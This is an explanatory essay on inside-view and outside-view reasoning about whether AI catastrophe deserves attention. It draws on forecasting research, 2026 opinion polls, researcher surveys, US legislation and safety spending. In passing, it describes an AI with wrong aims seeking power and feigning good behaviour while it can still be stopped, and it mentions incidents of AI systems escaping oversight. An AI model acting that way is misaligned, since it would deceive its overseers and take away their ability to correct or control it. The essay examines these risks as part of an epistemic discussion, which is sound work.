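# Inside-view and outside-view reasoning about whether AI safety deserves serious attention

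## What are the inside view and the outside view?

The inside view and the outside view are two ways of judging an uncertain question. A person taking the inside view reasons about the workings and details of the case at hand, while a person taking the outside view asks how similar cases turned out. Psychologists drew this distinction in the 1970s while studying why experts forecast badly. People now also use the terms when they argue about AI safety, the work of preventing severe harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them. In these arguments, people sometimes use "outside view" more loosely to include other people's beliefs and general rules of thumb.

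The contrast comes up in AI safety because many people's own assessment of the argument conflicts with how the people around them behave. Suppose a civil engineer reads the argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic and cannot find a flaw that seems fatal. Yet her colleagues, her old teachers and most of the able people she knows plan their careers and pensions as though no such danger existed. She may have seen something they missed, or she may have been taken in by something they sensibly ignored. Her reading of the argument is an inside view, and her unease about everyone else's indifference is some kind of outside view.

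The argument runs roughly as follows. AI companies are trying to build systems that match and then exceed people at nearly all intellectual work, including planning and acting for long periods without supervision. Engineers train such a system by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They cannot reliably tell from those numbers what the system will pursue in situations that training did not cover, so its aims could differ from those its makers intended. More resources help with almost any aim, and a system cannot achieve its aims if it is switched off. A capable system with the wrong aims would therefore have reason to gain power, and to behave well for as long as people could still stop it. If such systems became more capable than the people overseeing them, and competition pushed companies and governments to deploy them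 anyway, people could lose control permanently. The worst outcome would be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Sceptics dispute most of these steps. Some doubt that AI will reach such abilities soon, while others accept that it might but expect developers to find and fix faulty aims as they go.

### Where the terms come from

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) divides a forecaster's information into singular information, which concerns the particular case, and distributional information, which concerns the outcomes of similar cases. For someone predicting the sales of a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the sales figures of other novels are distributional. A reference class is the set of past cases with which the forecaster compares the new one, and a base rate is how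 often an outcome occurred in that class. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable.

They called one result of this habit the "planning fallacy", the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take despite knowing that earlier ones ran late. Part of the explanation is that small risks add up. A building is finished on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. If ten independent mishaps could each delay the work, and each has a 5 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. A planner who considers the mishaps one at a time, and finds each unlikely, will miss this. Asking how long such buildings usually take avoids the need to foresee particular mishaps, because past completion times already include the delays they caused.

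Kahneman and Tversky called these the internal and external approaches. The strategy researcher Dan Lovallo recalls in McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’* that he and Kahneman came up with the present names later, in about 1993. Their 1993 paper *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* blamed over-optimistic forecasts on the inside view and illustrated the point with a story from Kahneman's career.

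In 1976 Kahneman was on a team writing a high-school curriculum on judgement and decision making in Israel. About a year into the work, he asked everyone to write down how many more months they needed to finish a complete draft. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked one member, an expert on curriculum development, to think of other teams that had started from nothing, at a comparable stage in their work. The expert replied with some discomfort that about 40 per cent of those teams had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years to finish. When Kahneman asked how their own team compared, the expert judged it slightly below average. The team dropped the subject, carried on, and finished about eight years later.

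The story is instructive because the expert already knew about the other teams but did not use that knowledge when he wrote down his own estimate. It does not show that outside views are accurate. When Kahneman retold the episode in *McKinsey Quarterly*, he called the closeness of the outside forecast a fluke and said it was not evidence for the method.

Nor did the original proposal ask forecasters to throw the inside view away. Kahneman and Tversky set out five steps: choose a reference class, estimate how its outcomes spread, make an intuitive estimate for the case at hand, judge how well such intuitions predict outcomes, and pull the estimate towards the class average accordingly. As a formula:

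prediction = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between intuitive estimates and outcomes. Suppose novels of a certain type sell 10,000 copies on average, and an editor's intuitive estimate for a manuscript is 40,000. If the editor's estimates correlate with sales at 0.2, the formula gives 10,000 + 0.2 × 30,000, or 16,000 copies. The editor should predict the average for every book if r = 0, and can use the intuitive estimate unchanged if r = 1. Kahneman and Tversky offered the procedure as a suggestion that nobody had yet evaluated systematically.

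They also noted that the outside view sometimes lacks data. Some problems, they wrote, are "essentially unique", such as predicting the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 or the date of a cure for leukaemia, and the expert has little except singular information to go on. They added that long-term forecasting always lacks directly relevant distributional data. The effect of advanced AI on humanity's survival looks much more like the leukaemia question than like the sales of a novel.

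### What the planning experiments found

The best evidence for the outside view comes from studies of people predicting when they will finish things. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses and asked when they would submit. Their best guesses averaged 33.9 days. The 33 students who had submitted by the time the records closed took 55.5 days on average. Even the students' forecasts assuming everything went as badly as possible averaged only 48.6 days. Students who predicted a longer wait did tend to take longer (the correlation was 0.77), but as a group they expected to finish too early.

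In another of the studies, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a piece of coursework. Plans for the task made up 71 per cent of their thoughts, and problems with earlier work made up 1 per cent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of the case for AI risk, brought later experiments by Buehler's group to a wide audience in his essay *Planning Fallacy* (2007). In one experiment, participants who described exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected, on average, to finish more than a week before Christmas. Participants whom the researchers asked only for a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, so describing the details made the forecasts more optimistic but didn't make people finish earlier.

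Yudkowsky describes a study in which Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked about similar tasks, they said they usually finished one day before the deadline. The ten-day figure is doubtful, because a later review chapter by Buehler and colleagues puts the expectation at roughly two days. With either figure, the students' past experience predicted the outcome better than their plans did.

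A 1994 experiment by Buehler and colleagues complicates the lesson. They gave 123 students a computer exercise that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks, and the computer recorded when each student finished. Some students predicted their finishing time without any prompting. Others first recalled when they had finished similar assignments. The rest recalled this too, but before predicting they also worked out when they would finish the exercise if they kept to their usual pattern, and described how that might happen.

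| What students did before predicting | Predicted days | Actual days | Average size of error (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| Recalled them and linked them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 |

Remembering the past had no effect by itself. Linking it to the present removed the optimism, but individual predictions were still off by as much as before, some too early and others too late. These students said they typically finished about a day before a deadline, and predictions based on that alone would have been far too pessimistic. In a further study, observers who predicted when other people would finish made more use of past experience and guessed too late.

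The experiments establish that people planning their own work neglect their past experience, that detailed planning makes them more optimistic, and that past experience is a good corrective to that optimism. Buehler reports, in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), that formal comparison with past projects has improved forecasts for large construction projects. These findings don't establish that one should distrust detailed reasoning about everything, because the bias studied is towards expecting one's own plans to succeed. An AI company's confidence that it will solve its safety problems on schedule resembles that bias quite closely, but an outsider's fear that the company will fail does not.

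In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky explained why the homework result is so reliable. An observer has many past cases, all about as similar to one another as they are to the next one, and the same sort of process produces each result, as when drawing another ball from a barrel after many draws. He argued that self-improving AI has no comparable set of past cases, and that the success of using past completion times to predict when students will finish is no reason to stop listening to arguments about how an AI would work. Yudkowsky was defending his own forecasts, so he had an interest in the conclusion, but his point about the lack of comparable cases holds however one expects AI to turn out.

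### How the meaning spread

A post on Overcoming Bias, the blog of the economist Robin Hanson, brought the distinction to the online community where much of the early argument about AI risk took place, and its meaning widened as people there used it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, had once urged his colleagues to use the outside view much more. By the time he wrote *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) he thought that the term was doing more harm than good. He had compiled, from what he called fuzzy memory of hundreds of conversations, a list of things that people described as taking the outside view:

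- reference class forecasting, where a probability comes from how often similar events occurred in similar situations;
- extrapolating a trend, such as the growth of the world economy;
- using several methods and averaging the results, with intuition supplying the weights;
- correcting for a suspected bias, for example by pushing back one's forecast for powerful AI because the people around one are unusually excited about AI;
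- deferring to large groups, through expert surveys, markets or conventional wisdom;
- suspicion of weirdness, as when someone objects that AI risk sounds like science fiction or a doomsday cult;
- a feeling that such an event must be rare, sometimes with no reference class behind it;
- a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that estimates when transformative AI will arrive.

His list for "inside view" was just as mixed. It included detailed causal models (or, as some people use the term, models of any kind), expertise in a subject, intuitions that come from imagining a scenario closely, and extrapolating a trend with an argument for choosing that trend. It also included deferring to a few trusted people, although deferring to many was on the "outside view" list. Cotra's model was on both lists.

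People on either side of the AI debate can use reasoning from either list. In one of Kokotajlo's examples of an inside view, a person imagines today's AI designs with a trillion times more computing power and concludes that they still could not take over the world. By contrast, someone who worries about AI only because many AI researchers worry is taking an outside view in the loose sense.

Three items on the "outside" list matter most for the engineer. She may be thinking of base rates, such as how often past warnings of technological catastrophe came true. She may be deferring to others, reasoning that so many able people are unconcerned that they probably have a reason. Or the idea may just strike her as too strange to be true. In conversation, she could express any of these by saying "on the outside view, it's unlikely".

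Kokotajlo's main complaint was that people unjustifiably extend the good reputation of reference class forecasting to everything else called the outside view. The planning experiments compared predictions with a record of outcomes, and the record did well because it was a count of what had happened in cases of the same kind. The engineer has no such count when she defers to her colleagues. Whether they are a good guide depends on how much they know about AI and whether they formed their opinions separately, and experiments on essay deadlines provide no evidence about either. Her sense of strangeness is a reaction to how a claim sounds. It might be a reliable signal, but to find out, somebody would have to collect claims that once sounded equally strange and count how many proved true. She could then use that base rate instead of appealing to strangeness.

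The same goes for correcting a bias by feel. A person who decides that enthusiasts have biased their judgement, and so doubles their estimate of how long AI will take, has chosen the factor of two by intuition and has probably not asked which other biases push the opposite way. Kokotajlo did not object to any of these methods, including suspicion of weirdness, when used appropriately. He wanted people to name the method they were using, and guessed that only about a fifth of appeals to the outside view involved a reference class.

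He also disagreed with the claim that, since nobody has ever seen an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the full range of human abilities) take off, only the outside view can help. He called this exactly backwards, because the outside view would need a long record of past takeoffs to work well.

A reviewer on the forum LessWrong objected to dropping the term, arguing that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy" but nobody proposes to retire those words. Remembering to take the outside view had often improved the reviewer's own predictions. The reviewer suggested keeping the term and asking people who use it to say what more specific thing they mean. Kokotajlo thought this was sensible but still recommended dropping the term, because he doubted both that people share an understanding of it and that what the items on his lists have in common matters for finding the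 truth.

Another commenter located what unites them. The methods on the "outside" list look at patterns and the general shape of things. Those on the "inside" list look at mechanisms and depend on specific claims about how something works. On this account neither label makes an argument good or bad, and "outside" does not mean that science stands behind it. Hanson had said something close to this in his reply to *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, where he described a continuum. Outside views stay near surface features that everyone can check, and inside views use more internal concepts and longer chains of inference. (He also protested, with some justice, that he had engaged with Yudkowsky's detailed arguments at length and had never tried to halt the conversation.)

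These replies justify keeping the terms, but they don't answer Kokotajlo's complaint about borrowed authority. Arguments from patterns and mechanisms do need different checks: whether there are many similar cases for a pattern, and whether each link holds for a mechanism. However, classifying an argument as pattern-based doesn't show whether that particular pattern has a good track record.

### Impressions and all-things-considered beliefs

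One of the replacements Kokotajlo proposed is "independent impression". The copy of his essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk's site defines this as the view you would hold if you deferred to no one. Below, an impression is the credence (a degree of belief, expressed as a probability) that a person would hold from their own assessment alone. An all-things-considered belief is the credence they hold after allowing for others' views and their own likely errors.

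Suppose the engineer's impression, based only on the arguments, is that there is a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century. Ten colleagues whose judgement she respects each put the chance at 2 per cent. If she gives her own assessment half the weight and the group's the other half, she gets 11 per cent. She also knows that well-written books tend to persuade her too easily, so she lowers her estimate to 9 per cent, which is her all-things-considered belief. A strict policy of epistemic modesty would require her to give all eleven people equal weight if they were equally qualified. She would then have reached (20 + 10 × 2) ÷ 11, or about 3.6 per cent, before any adjustment for the books.

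Her impression is 20 per cent in every version of this calculation. The weight she gives to other people's views varies, and she cannot determine that weight from her reading of the argument alone.

It helps to keep both figures. She should base her decisions on the all-things-considered figure of 9 per cent, because it takes in everything she knows. But if a colleague asks what she made of the argument, the 20 is more useful. The 9 already includes the colleague's own 2 per cent and the opinions of nine other people whom the colleague may also have consulted, so a colleague who adjusts towards it will count those opinions twice. If all eleven people shared only their all-things-considered figures, they could seem close to agreement even if they had judged the argument very differently.

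## Does most of the world dismiss AI safety?

The engineer is uneasy because she assumes, without having checked, that the people around her dismiss the danger. She has only seen them go on planning careers and pensions. A colleague who does so may have considered the claim that AI could be catastrophic and rejected it, or he may never have considered it. He may accept the claim but think other problems matter more. Or he may think it is one of the most important problems and still do nothing, because he cannot see what a civil engineer could do about it.

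These four attitudes look the same from outside, but they differ as evidence. Suppose the engineer starts with even odds on whether the argument is sound, then learns that a well-informed colleague has studied it and rejected it. She thinks such a colleague would reject an unsound argument 80 per cent of the time and a sound one 40 per cent of the time. Rejection is therefore twice as likely if the argument is unsound, so her credence that it is sound should fall from 50 per cent to about 33. Now suppose she learns only that a colleague has done nothing about AI. If 99 people in 100 would do nothing about an unsound argument, and 95 in 100 would do nothing about a sound one, her credence should fall only to about 49 per cent. These figures are invented, but most people do nothing about most dangers, real or not, so inaction alone is weak evidence.

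A colleague who has never considered the claim gives her almost no evidence either way. A low ranking from one who has considered it is harder to interpret, because he might think a catastrophe is very unlikely, or that it is fairly likely but far off and so less urgent than the rent and hospital bills due now.

### The public is worried, but about other things first

Most published polls on this subject survey Americans, few of whom are relaxed about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. Between 24 and 28 September 2026, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important government priority.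 Respondents did not rate every worthy goal this highly. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), only about half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

Other pollsters got similar answers. In a February survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63 per cent of Americans said "too quickly", 19 per cent said "about the right pace", 2 per cent said "too slowly" and 16 per cent were not sure. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported a September poll in which half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. Just before the midterm elections, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, meaning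 systems far more capable than people.

Concern about AI is common in both parties, though the size of the gap between them is uncertain. When YouGov (2026) polled Americans in late May and early June, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. AP-NORC's September figures were 76 per cent for Democrats and 54 per cent for Republicans. President Trump had by then spoken against slowing AI down, and Republicans may have moved towards his position, but two polls by different organisations are not enough to show that they did.

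None of this shows that the public accepts the argument about losing control of AI. A person can think AI is moving too fast because of electricity bills, cheating in schools or unemployment. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll published in March, found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The broadest measure of unease has also barely changed. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. It found that 52 per cent were more concerned than excited, up from 50 per cent a year earlier, and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, down from 10 per cent. The question is about daily life, so someone who enjoys using a chatbot but fears what its successors might do has no obvious answer.

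Polls that ask people to choose among problems give a different result. Gallup regularly asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Interviewers offer no list, and people may name more than one problem. For the July 2026 round, Gallup (2026) telephoned 1,200 adults, with a margin of error of 4 points. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has no separate category for AI. In September 2026, 1 per cent of people named the nearest category, "advancement of computers/technology", while 30 per cent named the government or poor leadership, 13 per cent the cost of living and 10 per cent immigration. Some worries about AI may be counted under unemployment, but only 1 per cent named that either.

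Questions about elections give much the same result. In July, Pew Research Center asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted to hear their local candidates for Congress discuss. Economic issues came first with 29 per cent. AI does not appear in Pew's chart of the answers, *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026), which omits any answer given by fewer than 4 per cent. In *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, Saad (2026) reports that by late October voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran.

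Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* describes polling by Blue Rose Research in which AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. This is compatible with Gallup's figures, because AI can outrank those three issues and still rank far below the cost of living. In September, only 1 per cent of Gallup's respondents named the environment first, 1 per cent named abortion, and fewer still named guns.

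A low ranking is also weak evidence that people disbelieve in the danger. Gallup's question is about the country's problems "today", and a person who expects an AI disaster in fifteen years could honestly answer "inflation". To find out what respondents believe about the danger itself, a pollster would have to ask how likely they think a disaster is and when they expect it.

It is harder to establish how many people have never considered the claim, and the available measures are indirect. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* reports that 70 per cent of Americans describe themselves as somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64 per cent in 2024. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that 38 per cent of adults said in November 2025 that they never used AI for personal activities, down from 51 per cent that April. Neither figure measures how many people have encountered the argument.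 Someone who uses a chatbot every day may feel well informed about AI without having heard why a capable system with the wrong aims might resist being switched off, while someone who has never used one may have read a book about extinction. Many more people have probably absorbed a general idea that AI might escape control than have followed the steps of the argument.

A truck driver from Minnesota told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, the film in which machines turn on humanity, and said he did not know where AI would end up. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he added. His answer does not fit neatly into any of the categories, but he has not rejected the claim. If the engineer saw only that he kept driving his truck, she could easily mistake his sense of powerlessness for disbelief.

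The widest international comparison available comes from Gallup, which surveyed about 1,000 people aged 15 or over in each of 107 countries between March and October 2025. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) gives the main result in its headline. The survey measures which problems people put first, not what they think about AI, and we can't assume that opinion in Lagos or Jakarta matches the American polls.

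### Most AI researchers do not rule the danger out

The engineer might reasonably give less weight to the public's opinion than to that of people who build AI for a living. The largest survey of them is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues published in January 2024. In October 2023, they questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The answers therefore predate three years of rapid progress.

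Grace and her colleagues wrote several versions of the question about catastrophe and gave different versions to different people. "Disempowerment" here means that humanity permanently and severely loses power over its own future.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 16% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI causes human extinction or disempowerment | 10% | 19% |
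| Future AI advances cause human extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 14% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be more probable than all the ways together. Yet the median answer was twice as high when the question mentioned loss of control. Each version went to different people, so no one contradicted themselves, but the group's answers are inconsistent. Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of AI progress, where two questions described nearly the same event. Respondents in aggregate gave a 50 per cent chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50 per cent chance that it would be possible to automate every occupation fully only by 2116.

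Answers this unstable suggest that many researchers had no settled figure in mind and came up with one when asked, so it would be wrong to treat 5 per cent as the profession's considered estimate. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers invited took part, and they may also differ from those who did not.

Even so, the results suggest that the field does not dismiss the danger as nonsense. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. About 70 per cent wanted AI safety research to be given higher priority. At the same time, 68 per cent thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, so many respondents evidently expected things to go well while still seeing a real chance of disaster.

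AI researchers are divided, and some well-known ones reject the claim outright. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has argued for years that fears of AI taking over are baseless. If he has understood the argument he rejects, his rejection is the kind of evidence that lowered the engineer's credence from 50 per cent to about 33 in the example above. A 2025 survey of 111 AI experts examined how familiar they are with the arguments.

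### Governments have written more than they have enacted

By late 2026 the US Congress no longer treated AI catastrophe as an eccentric subject. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress on 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system for evaluating advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models.

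- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before the companies used them internally. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities.

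A legislator who thought loss of control was science fiction would have little reason to propose a legal limit on the growth of AI's abilities. Still, none of the three had become law. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay its biggest weakness.

That autumn, Congress had already shown much more concern about AI than willingness to vote on it. In mid-September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. The same week, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed three ideas: Kennedy's "kill switch", a ban on superintelligence from Bernie Sanders, and Hawley's safety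 bill. Senators expected none of them to advance. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that 11 AI bills had cleared committee in the House over the summer and none had reached the floor.

The public's priorities may explain part of this. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) surveyed senior congressional staff on which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Ninety-three per cent named inflation and the cost of living, and 6 per cent named AI or data centres. A politician who privately takes the risk seriously but believes voters do not rank it highly has a reason to spend time on something else. In that case, the legislature's inaction partly reflects the public's ranking, and the engineer should not count it as a separate judgement that the danger is small.

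The executive branch has done more, although its position is mixed. Trump has resisted a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage. Yet Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's approval rule would in effect put the administration's existing approach into law. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

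The American and Chinese governments have also discussed AI safety with each other. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* reported that Washington announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September 2026. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said afterwards that they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without giving details, and the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". Neither phrase commits either government to anything, but they do show that both rivals saw some advantage in being seen to take the subject seriously.

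### The companies say it is dangerous and build it anyway

Oddly, some calls for limits on AI come from the companies that make the most advanced systems. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called for standards to keep people in control of the future. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company show it has adequate safeguards before going past each limit. They also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. In October, Fortune had described leaders of several leading AI companies calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

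OpenAI has not stopped developing stronger models while it waits for agreement. A cynic would say that its leaders don't believe their own warnings, which advertise the product's power and might lead to rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. A more charitable reading is that each company expects the others to carry on if it stops, so it would lose a great deal by stopping alone and make nobody safer. Both readings fit the behaviour. The proposal is slight evidence for the charitable one, because a limit on capability would restrict what OpenAI sells. But OpenAI gives up nothing until its competitors agree, so the proposal is weaker evidence of sincerity than a pause would be.

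A company's lobbying also shows how worried it is, and shows it better than its public statements do, because lobbying puts the company's influence behind particular rules. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and read as if commercial interest had won over concern about safety. However, this is an opinion piece about a leaked discussion draft, and a company might favour a modest bill because it thinks a stronger one would fail.

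The companies' leaders say in public that the danger is real, so the companies' behaviour does not support the idea that the people closest to the technology have looked for danger and found none. People disagree about how sincere the leaders are and whether they are right.

### Money and people

Spending shows the gap between concern and action most clearly, although nobody keeps good records of it. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that organisations working on AI safety employed the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time people, roughly 600 on technical research and 500 on policy and other work. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put worldwide corporate investment in AI at $252 billion in 2024, including mergers and acquisitions.

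If each of the 1,100 people cost $300,000 a year, which is a guess, the total would be $330 million, or about 0.13 per cent of the corporate investment. At twice the cost per person, it would still be under 0.3 per cent. The headcount and the investment figure are both a year or two old, and both fields have grown since, but safety would have had to grow several hundred times faster to close the gap.

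The comparison understates safety work in some ways and overstates it in others. McAleese's estimate leaves out most of the staff who keep AI products from producing fraud or abuse, and some of their methods also help control advanced systems. It also leaves out the computing power companies devote to safety experiments. But some work counted as safety research makes AI more useful and so speeds up its development.

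The ratio is good evidence that AI safety is neglected, but it doesn't show that the danger is unreal or that people secretly think it negligible. Researchers who sincerely gave a 5 per cent chance of human extinction would presumably want more than about a tenth of one per cent of the money to go on preventing it, but they do not control the $252 billion. Investors do, and they put money into AI because they expect to keep the profits. If safety research prevents a catastrophe, everyone benefits, including companies that paid nothing towards it, so each investor has a reason to leave the cost to others. Economists would therefore expect too little spending on safety whether or not the danger was real.

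### How the subject became respectable

In 2005 very few people worked on AI safety. The Singularity Institute, a small charity that Yudkowsky had helped found in 2000, was almost the only organisation devoted to it, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom was just opening the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Many leading AI researchers signed it, partly because its wording was mild.

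In March 2023 the same charity took a different tone, publishing a letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

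By September 2026 the claim had spread to organisations with no special interest in AI. Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies signed a letter to the Senate, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), which said that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". Specialist groups such as the Center for AI Safety's political arm also signed it.

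Whether this history supports the claim depends on why people changed their minds. Beliefs can spread because evidence for them accumulates, but also through money, publicity and imitation. The signatures on these letters are not independent. The same two or three charities organised several of the letters, and someone who signs after seeing Hinton's name adds much less evidence than someone who reached the same view alone.

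Part of the change seems to be a response to events. The 2023 letters came a few months after ChatGPT showed a mass audience what language models could do, and the 2026 letter cites incidents that summer in which AI systems escaped human oversight. Rapid progress supports the claim that AI may come to match or exceed people, which sceptics in 2005 could dismiss as remote, but it does not show that such systems will have the wrong aims. The incidents bear more directly on aims and control, though breaking a rule during a task is much less than taking power permanently. The engineer does better to weigh the progress and the incidents themselves than the number of people they impressed, because weighing both would count the same evidence twice.

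Anyone who argued in 2005 that the claim was probably false because no serious person believed it was treating serious people's opinions as evidence. Once Hinton, Bengio and a good part of the Senate take the claim seriously, that person has to consider it at least somewhat more likely, or else admit that the earlier argument was never their real reason for doubting it. The change can be small, because serious people follow fashions too.

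### Which form of the premise is still true?

As of December 2026, there is no good evidence that most people have considered the danger and rejected it. Majorities of Americans want AI developed more slowly and kept under human control, the typical researcher in the largest survey gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 5 per cent chance, and heads of AI companies ask for limits. Most people may well never have considered the detailed argument, especially in countries where pollsters haven't asked about it, but that gives the engineer no reason to doubt what she read.

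Still, very few people treat AI as the most important problem, and even those who say it might be catastrophic devote little money, law or working time to preventing it. This is a weaker premise than the one she began with, and it leaves open how likely her colleagues think a catastrophe is. She could learn more from a few conversations with them than from watching them pay into their pensions. A colleague who says "I read the same book, and the third step doesn't work" gives her much more evidence than one who says "I've never really thought about it", even though both had behaved the same way until she asked.

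## What does the record of similar predictions show?

A colleague who has never thought about the argument can still give the engineer a reason to doubt it. He might say that people have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and the world is still here. He can say this without knowing anything about AI, because he is comparing the claim with others of its kind and counting how many came true. This is an outside view in the strict sense, and if done well, such a count would deserve real weight.

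The claim that advanced AI could be catastrophic is hard to classify. It is a prediction of doom, but it is also a forecast about a technology and about a break in economic history, and each description puts it in a different reference class with a different record. Hanson and Yudkowsky began arguing about which class to use more than twenty years ago, and people on LessWrong are still having much the same argument.

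### A proposal to count

In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) asked members of a mailing list whether they were making the mistake Kahneman had described. He suggested that they might be overestimating the pace of technical change because they imagined how an innovation would come about instead of looking at how long similar innovations had taken.

Yudkowsky replied that no past situation was similar enough to AI for this to work. He argued that an outside view needs cases that are close to "independent and identically distributed", meaning repeated draws from one unchanging source. Without such cases, he said, there was no outside view of when AI would arrive, only analogies, which people tend to choose after deciding what the answer ought to be.

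Hanson answered that useful comparisons don't need such strict conditions, and that even predictions of supposedly unprecedented events form a class. One could collect cases where someone predicted an event and said nothing else was like it, then work out how often the event happened and how long it took.

Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, objected that Hanson already had a good idea of what he would find in that class when he chose it. He asked why Hanson had not chosen predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names, like Hanson's, end in N. Nor could anyone look the cases up. Whoever compiled the list would have to decide what belonged on it, and would tend to remember the successes or failures that suited their point. Yudkowsky wrote that in a genuine outside view, one can open a statistical paper or ask an expert what happened the last dozen times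 someone tried much the same thing. Kahneman's curriculum team met this standard because other curriculum teams were obviously the right comparison.

Yudkowsky's statistical condition is too strict. No two drivers are alike, yet insurers predict accident rates well from drivers who are only roughly similar. His worry about selection is harder to dismiss, but researchers could reduce the problem by setting the inclusion rules in advance and having people with no stake in AI collect the cases. Hanson proposed the count but did not carry it out, so the engineer would still have to apply his method to get a number.

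### Zero successes out of how many?

*Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, a 2010 LessWrong post by the blogger taw, discusses belief in the Singularity, a sudden and drastic speeding-up of technological change that most believers expect AI to cause. taw placed it among "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", a class taw described as huge, with a success rate of 0 per cent. Readers who disagreed could look for a class in which such predictions usually succeed, or show that in some kinds of situation outside views fail and people can still predict reliably.

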